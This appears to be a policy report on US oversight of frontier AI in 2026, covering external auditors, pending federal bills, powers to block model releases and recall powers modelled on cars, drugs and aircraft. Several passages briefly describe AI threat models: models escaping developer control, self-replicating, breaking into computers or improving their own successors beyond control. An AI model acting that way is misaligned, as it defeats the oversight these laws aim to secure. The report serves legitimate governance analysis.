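All these evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that independent groups without a relationship with the companies often cannot get full access to models and training data. An evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay them.

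### The deadline of 31 December

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft, which lets CAISSI test its models, did not sign. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month.

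The deadline has no legal force of its own. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, likewise calls the pledges voluntary. Companies have a real incentive to meet the deadline, because missing it may annoy an administration that buys their products and controls their exports, but officials cannot fine them for breaking the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, so it might have a case if a company flatly broke a public promise, but a promise merely to hire somebody is easy to keep.

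Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to start a month before the companies' 31 January deadline for adopting minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor may arrive before there is anything to check the company against. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, such a committee would choose the auditor, but here managers may well have chosen one before the committee meets.

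Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but hardly enough to negotiate access to confidential systems and clear the auditor's staff to use them. The deadline will still be useful if it gets developers to bring in auditors and Congress or the White House later defines what those auditors must do.

### Audits in state law and federal bills

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. As of July, the Illinois Act was the only American AI law to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Act sets rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access, and requires the auditor to respect the developer's security and confidentiality. Developers must keep each full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

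In Congress, under the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organisations", private bodies that large developers would hire to audit them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes CAISI's director as both licensing and overseeing these organisations. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a developer that broke the rules could have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation.

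Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into a bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates checking a company's compliance from judging whether its precautions are good enough. Both apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

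| | Annual compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | A verification organisation with a federal licence |
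| What it examines | Whether the developer follows its own published framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough, including from internal use |
| Timing | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| First recipient | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| Public version | A summary and a redacted report | The same |

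*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the ongoing assessment would cover roughly five companies. These companies would also have to undergo the annual audit.

The bill includes some safeguards for independence, though developers would still choose their own auditors. A developer could pay its annual auditor but could not make the fee depend on the result. A licensed verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company would have no formal opportunity to soften the wording first.

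After a critical assessment, the company would have 14 days to explain in writing how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that plan was adequate. A company that refused access or failed to respond could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The text does not require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, although later regulations might. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

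The standard for an adequate precaution is loose. A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this for a frontier model, so one verifier might expect a model to cure several diseases and accept a risk that another would find intolerable, and both could defend their answers.

The system would also be slow to start. If the July text became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Even if the government licensed a verifier that day, the companies could wait until 30 June 2028 to hire one.

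Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It also relies on private verifiers, but within a system that requires official approval before a release. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues say a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

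### Objections to private auditors

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one later. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which provided the expertise but meant that each was tested by a direct competitor. Supporters of private auditing expect demand to create a profession, as it did in accounting after Congress made audits compulsory for listed companies in the 1930s. The FRONTIER Act allows verifiers to subcontract specialised work and calls for annual reports from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain. This is a reasonable approach for a law that takes effect in 2028, but it does little for six companies looking for auditors in the same four weeks.

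Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market in which verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. The July bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy.

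That would give verifiers a strong reason to report bad news. But competition can also reward leniency, and the threat of closure weakens when few firms are left. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because a conviction might have destroyed it and left only three large auditors. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, removing a threat that accountants have to take seriously. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be a more direct remedy than competition.

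NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The worry is legitimate, since stolen model weights could be worth billions. But auditors can work on the developer's premises and machines without taking a copy away. The July bill lets companies require this for the annual audit and restrict note-taking. Such rules can go too far, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. For licensed verifiers, the bill requires security rules to be narrowly tailored and the report to disclose any serious limit on access.

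A developer can write easy rules and pay an auditor to confirm that it follows them. The ongoing assessment would address this by having verifiers judge the rules themselves, and verifiers could update their methods without waiting for Congress. Smaller developers would get only the compliance audit, which makes sense if their models are less dangerous. But a company can build a dangerous model before it has earned $5 billion, and the compliance audit would then leave out the most important question, whether the company's rules are good enough.

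### Telling a real audit from a nominal one

The companies will probably announce their auditors with some fanfare, and a well-known name is weak evidence of a thorough audit. These signs are more informative:

- Independent directors or a public body chose the auditor, and managers cannot dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The auditor does not sell the company other services.
- The report identifies the versions of the models that the auditor examined and covers those the company uses internally. An audit of an early version says little about a later one.
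- The auditor selected some of the records, tests and employees itself. If the company prepared the whole file, the auditor has mainly checked the company's presentation.
- The report lists what the auditor asked for and did not get, and how long it had to work.
- The auditor can send its findings to the authorities without the company's approval. If the company controls the public version, the auditor can at least say so.
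- The company has changed something because of the audit, such as a test, a safeguard or a release date, and the auditor has gone back to check.

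## Blocking a release

An auditor can report that a model is too dangerous to release, but the developer may release it anyway. To stop a release, officials need legal authority. Congress could require developers to get a licence first, let officials order a halt when a test goes badly, or let officials ask a court for an injunction, a judge's order forbidding the release. Proposals of all three kinds were circulating in Congress in the autumn of 2026, and none had become law.

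### Licence, order or injunction

Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until the developer convinces an official that it is fit for release, so officials do not have to act quickly to block it. But safe models are also held up if officials do nothing, which may happen because they lack staff or fear blame for a mistake. Congress can instead allow an activity to go ahead unless officials object by a deadline. Drug regulation uses both approaches. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

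An AI law that let developers release a model once a review deadline had passed would depend heavily on the reviewer's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may proceed if CAISI runs out of time. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with the evaluations. If five developers each released six frontier models a year, and each evaluation occupied a team for six weeks, CAISI would need four teams, since one team can manage about eight evaluations a year. Its $10 million budget would pay for about nine specialists per team, with nothing left for computing.

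If the law relies on orders to block a release, the developer may release its model unless an official issues one, which the official normally has to justify. An official with good evidence can act within a day. But if nobody has tested the model in time, the official has no evidence to cite, and the developer releases the model.

An injunction also leaves the developer free to release the model until the government persuades a judge to stop it. Federal courts normally consider whether the government is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, and which side the balance of hardship and the public interest favor. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but a contested hearing may take weeks. The government must also identify a law that the release would break. Without a statute on dangerous models, it has to argue that the danger falls under older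 laws, such as those on consumer protection or public nuisance. In September 2026, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The law also has to settle how likely the harm must be. Suppose that blocking a model costs society D in lost benefits, and that releasing it leads with probability p to a catastrophe costing H. Blocking is then worthwhile when:

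p × H > D, or p > D/H

If a delay costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, officials should block the model at any probability above 1 per cent. A law that required them to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Drafters in 2026 mostly avoided this mistake by requiring officials to prove a risk instead. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, requires a "foreseeable and material risk", but sets no numerical threshold for "material".

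### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on 8 September 2023. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The framework set no pass mark for the tests and no level of penalty, but it would have let the new body and injured people take companies to court. The senators went further than Altman by including GPT-4, since he had wanted licences only for more powerful future systems. They never turned the whole framework into a bill.

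Critics of licensing have long objected that it protects the companies that already hold licences. If the threshold is high, delay would probably hurt small developers more than paperwork would. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which costs about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A company that can afford that can also afford lawyers and testers. But a start-up with one model and enough money for a year may not survive a six-month wait for the agency's decision, while a large company can keep selling its previous model. A fixed deadline for the agency would therefore help small developers more than a lower fee.

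The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to users in the United States, and either had general-purpose ability or were designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber operations. The office would design an evaluation for these models and review them before deployment, looking only at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill included penalties. It also required Senate confirmation of the office's head and staff expertise in four technical fields, and it let up to 50 employees earn more than the normal federal pay scales allow.

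The Romney bill defined deployment as giving anyone outside the developer access to a model, and expressly included the release of an open-weight model. The review therefore would not have covered a company's own use of its models. The bill's standard, like that of every later proposal, was harder for open-weight developers to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can satisfy a reviewer by adding filters and watching for misuse, but users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model. This difficulty is unwelcome to researchers and small firms that depend on free models, but it reflects a real difference in risk. The bill lapsed 15 days after it was introduced, when that Congress ended and Romney retired from the Senate.

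Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have required less than their 2023 outline. It covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and give the department the materials it requested, and could not deploy a system until they had complied. The penalty was at least $1 million a day, which a company might accept if the model earned more than that. But the bill did not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that complied could lawfully release one that did badly. The results would help the department draw up a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress could then decide whether to enact it. The bill had not passed by December 2026.

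### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block models it judged unsafe, and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, summarising a Reuters report, names the senators as John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. A month later the senators still seemed far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

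Cruz also blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. That is about twice as long as METR had with o3, though access alone would only have given the testers time. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September.

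The table compares the other main proposals.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Standard | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Federal government; extent of the power still under negotiation | Before release of the most advanced models | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides afresh and weighs the harm of blocking | Overrides frontier safety laws |
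| FRONTIER Act, July text, revised in November | Commerce Secretary | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including inside the company | A written finding that the Secretary must be able to justify | July text overrides; revision leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act, December | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before each release of an advanced model | Official approval, with private verifiers doing the assessment | Leaves stronger laws in place |
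| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Commerce Secretary | Before internal use or release, and at any time in an emergency | Safety standards set by the government | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

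The Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, because the department's whole case would rest on it, but the wording could still tip a close decision towards release. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law.

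A good reason to involve a court is that an official who can block any model can also punish a company for its politics, and Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. But courts are slow, and people could copy an open-weight model worldwide before a judge ruled. An emergency order that officials can issue at once, and that a court reviews soon afterwards, deals with both problems better.

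**The FRONTIER Act.** The July version takes roughly that form. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders could block a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

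The developer could release the model if officials failed to act at the start or later failed to renew the order. That protects developers from an order that continues after the reasons for it have gone. It also means the office needs good staff throughout, and the July bill provides little beyond an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same complaint.

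Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether the government should set the standard. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that private specialists would judge companies' precautions and that the Commerce Department would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups demanded binding government standards in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, because companies "cannot be trusted" to write the rules themselves. The critics have the better argument about slow dangers, because a model that helps to build its own successor may become harder to control over several months, with no day on which officials could easily call the risk imminent. Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for such recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim,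 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The July text also leaves unclear whether a developer can defend a model by showing that a foreign one already offers the same help, as open-weight developers are likely to argue. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with weapons only if that assistance "is not publicly available". Another part excuses a model for repeating public information, but only if the information is available from something other than an AI model. A developer could cite the first clause and the Secretary the second. Congress should settle the point. Blocking an American model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous Chinese one, but accepting the defence too readily would let the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone.

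Schiff's **MONITOR Act** comes closest to the licences the Senate was asked for in 2023, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That also makes it the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, the stopping of speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, take the matter to court itself and carry the burden of proof. An ordinary licence puts that burden on the applicant, who also has to wait for a decision.

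Courts have not settled whether this reasoning applies to AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code could be speech and that requiring a licence to export it was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Model weights are harder to describe as speech, because no person can read them, and the government would argue that it was regulating what a model can do. Courts have occasionally accepted prior restraint when the danger was grave. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A licensing requirement for AI would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had short deadlines, covered only severe dangers and gave the developer a prompt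 hearing. Blocking a model that runs on a company's servers would be easier to defend than stopping a researcher from publishing one.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. The draft's powers extend beyond emergencies. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government standards before a company used them internally or released them, and that the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require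 a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, something no earlier bill had covered.

The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. The July FRONTIER text is somewhat quicker, with 180 days for the main rules and a year for large developers to publish their safety frameworks. An agency needs time to write standards that will withstand legal challenges, but until it finishes, the Secretary would have an emergency power and no agreed standard for using it.

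Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed going further than any of these bills, by permanently banning AI "superintelligence" and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

All bills still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. In the next one, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to their 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The White House therefore has a strong say in any power to block a release, including the limits on how the White House itself could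 use that power.

### What the White House does without a statute

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach took shape over the summer of 2026 and has no single legal basis. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created the voluntary scheme and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit. Ten days later, Lutnick's export order led Anthropic to shut off two models.

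OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first limited access to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its announcement confirms that it did this because officials asked. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives, and two cases are not many, but a company whose competitor has just lost two products will take such a request seriously.

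Twelve days passed between the limited preview and the reported clearance, a delay short enough to be justified if officials learned anything useful from it. The usual objection to blocking a release, that delay deprives people of useful tools and helps foreign competitors, is much weaker for a two-week wait than for a six-month one. Officials have not made public what they examined in those 12 days. Because the White House has not published its August framework, a developer that has not seen it cannot know what would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. A licensing law would at least solve both problems by making the requirements public.

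The companies signed their accord with the White House on 29 September, although Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. The White House then put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the new SI Force. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 2025, to set up incident reporting. Clayton's position gives the task force access to the intelligence agencies and the president but no legal power to stop a release, and the accord is not binding.

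So a company could lawfully refuse most of what the administration has asked for, including showing officials a model, delaying a launch or staying in the accord, but it would have to obey a valid export control order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of technology abroad and to most foreign nationals inside the United States. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company challenging an order would have to argue that the order exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

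The Act does not mention dangerous AI models, and an export order legally leaves a company free to serve Americans. But a company running a public chatbot can't easily tell which users are citizens, so it may have to withdraw the model from everyone. A judge might object to officials using an export law to control domestic sales. Open-weight developers can also argue that export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, but an order issued before publication could still apply to them.

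The July FRONTIER text would limit this sort of improvisation by making its own emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage. The Center for American Progress wants any future power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to override the president. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever law the president relies on, an important condition because officials in a hurry will avoid a careful procedure if Congress leaves a quicker one available.

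### How the companies' positions changed

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency and compulsory tests. At another Senate hearing, on 8 May 2025, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be if the United States adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and someone can support light licensing while opposing the heavy kind. But Altman did not repeat his 2023 request at the hearing, and his new position matched his company's commercial interest more closely than the old one had.

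Altman changed his position again in 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI promised in September, as Anthropic had, to slow its work down, and it suspended the training of its strongest models. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people "in control of the future", a weaker request than an agency that can block a release.

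Amodei first asked that models pass tests before deployment. By 2025 he was asking for a much weaker duty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk. Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 brought back a narrow power to block releases.

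A month later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. These proposals are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to his own company's draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new for the draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation but is not persuaded, because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept.

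David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself, usually to the disadvantage of competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies have often welcomed rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, and Anthropic has a great deal to protect, having sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

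The plan's details fit the accusation poorly. A wait before using a much stronger model would first delay whichever developer has one, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Competitors further behind could use the time to catch up. The leaked October draft is better evidence of capture, though not the kind Sacks had in mind. It would have let evaluators certify themselves, kept the Commerce Department from setting standards for them and required the government to go to court before blocking anything. Those terms would have suited every large developer, including those that have never asked for regulation.

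## Ordering a released model off the market

A power to block releases doesn't help once a dangerous model is in use. Amodei told the senators to expect dangerous models to reach users, "perhaps repeatedly", because tests would sometimes be wrong. Congress has not given any agency the power to recall a general-purpose AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to get two such models withdrawn worldwide for more than two weeks.

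### Russell's recall rule

The list of forbidden behaviours in Russell's July testimony included self-replication, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that December, added revealing classified national security information.

A system that did one of these things would have to leave the market at once, and its provider could face a fine. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell says the company would have to demonstrate that the system "will never do that again" before it could return.

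His termination obligation would require providers to build in a shutdown mechanism and use it themselves. It is meant for emergencies that move too fast for a regulator. An official might need a day to read the evidence and sign an order, and in that time a program that doubled its copies every hour would go from one copy to almost 17 million.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats every listed fault alike. A chatbot that falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes has done real harm, but its developer can work on the problem while people keep using it. A system that breaks into other computers has to stop at once. A law based on Russell's list would work better if it required immediate withdrawal only for the most serious faults and set a deadline for repairing the others.

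### Would the threat of recall pay for safety?

Russell told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI. He put investment in start-ups pursuing human-level AI at roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all the sciences it supports. He expected the threat of recall to direct some of that money towards safety, because a company that might go out of business for breaking a rule would have a strong reason to find out how its system worked, or to redesign the system so that it could be understood.

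Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose that a recall would cost a company L, and that spending on safety would cut the yearly chance of a recall from q₀ to q₁. The spending pays for itself if it costs less per year than:

(q₀ − q₁) × L

If a model earns $10 billion a year in profit and a recall would last six months, the lost profit, L, is $5 billion. Research that cut the chance of a recall from 10 to 4 per cent would then be worth up to $300 million a year. If the recall lasted 18 days, as the Commerce Department's did in 2026, L would be about $490 million and the same research would be worth only about $30 million.

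The threat therefore works only if companies believe that officials would order a long recall. Russell's condition for return, proof that the fault will never happen again, makes that harder to believe. Testing can show only that a fault is rare, and nobody has another way to provide that proof for current models. Strictly applied, the condition would permanently ban the model and any competitor with the same weakness. Officials would hesitate to do that to products with hundreds of millions of users, and companies would expect them to hesitate.

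Russell might well accept such a ban, since he wants developers to replace today's models with ones they understand. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how soon anyone can build a useful model of that kind. Until then, a recall law needs a condition that a careful company can meet, such as a measured failure rate below a set limit and monitoring that would detect the fault if it returned.

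The threat of a recall can also encourage companies to hide faults. Engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own tests may be the only one who knows about it. So a recall law has to punish concealment more severely than the fault itself, and show some leniency to companies that report promptly.

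### How recall works for other products

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 sets out the recall procedure for cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and fix the cars for free. NHTSA also collects complaints and crash reports, and can open an investigation. If it concludes that a model is probably defective, it usually asks the company for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA publishes an initial decision and hears evidence from the company and the public. It can then order the company to notify owners and to repair, replace or buy back the cars. A company that still refuses faces a lawsuit and fines. Few disputes get that far, because a public accusation from NHTSA hurts sales.

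Other agencies have similar powers, but the laws differ over whether the company can argue its case before or after it has to stop selling.

| Product and agency | What the agency must find | When the company can object | What the agency can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (NHTSA) | A safety defect, or a breach of a safety standard | Before the final order | Notice to owners, and a free repair, replacement or refund |
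| Consumer products (Consumer Product Safety Commission) | A substantial product hazard | At a formal hearing before the order | An end to sales, notice to buyers, and a repair, replacement or refund |
| Medical devices (FDA) | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Within 10 days of an order to stop distribution and use | A recall, but not from individual patients |
| Food (FDA) | A reasonable probability that contamination or an undeclared allergen will cause serious harm or death | Within two days of an order to stop distribution, after a chance to act voluntarily | A recall |
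| Aircraft (Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | An unsafe condition | In an emergency, after the order | A ban on flying the aircraft until the operator fixes the problem |

Holding a hearing before the order protects companies from mistaken orders, but it can take years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over more than 400,000 hazardous items, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors, and issued its final order in January 2025. If a danger is imminent, the commission can go straight to a federal court. The food and device laws are better models for AI, because they let the agency stop distribution first and hear the company within days.

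The FDA cannot order the recall of most drugs. Congress has given it that power only over controlled substances, such as opioids, and biological products, such as vaccines. For other drugs, it has to ask the manufacturer to recall them, though it can also have stock seized through the courts or withdraw its approval. Manufacturers nearly always agree, partly because they will need the FDA's approval for their next product. So when Marcus asked for an AI regulator like the FDA that could also "call things back", he was asking for a power the FDA lacks over most drugs. The government's AI testers cannot order recalls either, and they also lack the approval power that helps the FDA get manufacturers to agree to them.

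Aviation shows how costly a long withdrawal can be. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and did not let it fly again until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the flight-control software, and airlines had to retrain their pilots. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. It was close to what Russell had in mind, with immediate withdrawal and no return until the maker had dealt with the fault. The grounding pushed Boeing to repair that fault, but did not make the company careful enough to prevent another. In January 2024 a panel blew off a different 737 MAX in mid-flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

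Blumenthal had dealt with recalls as Connecticut's attorney general and warned the July hearing that many consumers ignore them. He concluded that a recall needed "teeth" and "a cop on the AI beat". By common estimates, about a quarter of recalled cars in the United States never get repaired, because their owners don't bring them in. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this problem by changing the model for everyone at once, much as Tesla can with its cars.

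### Tesla's recall by software update

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It updated their software over the internet, adding more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

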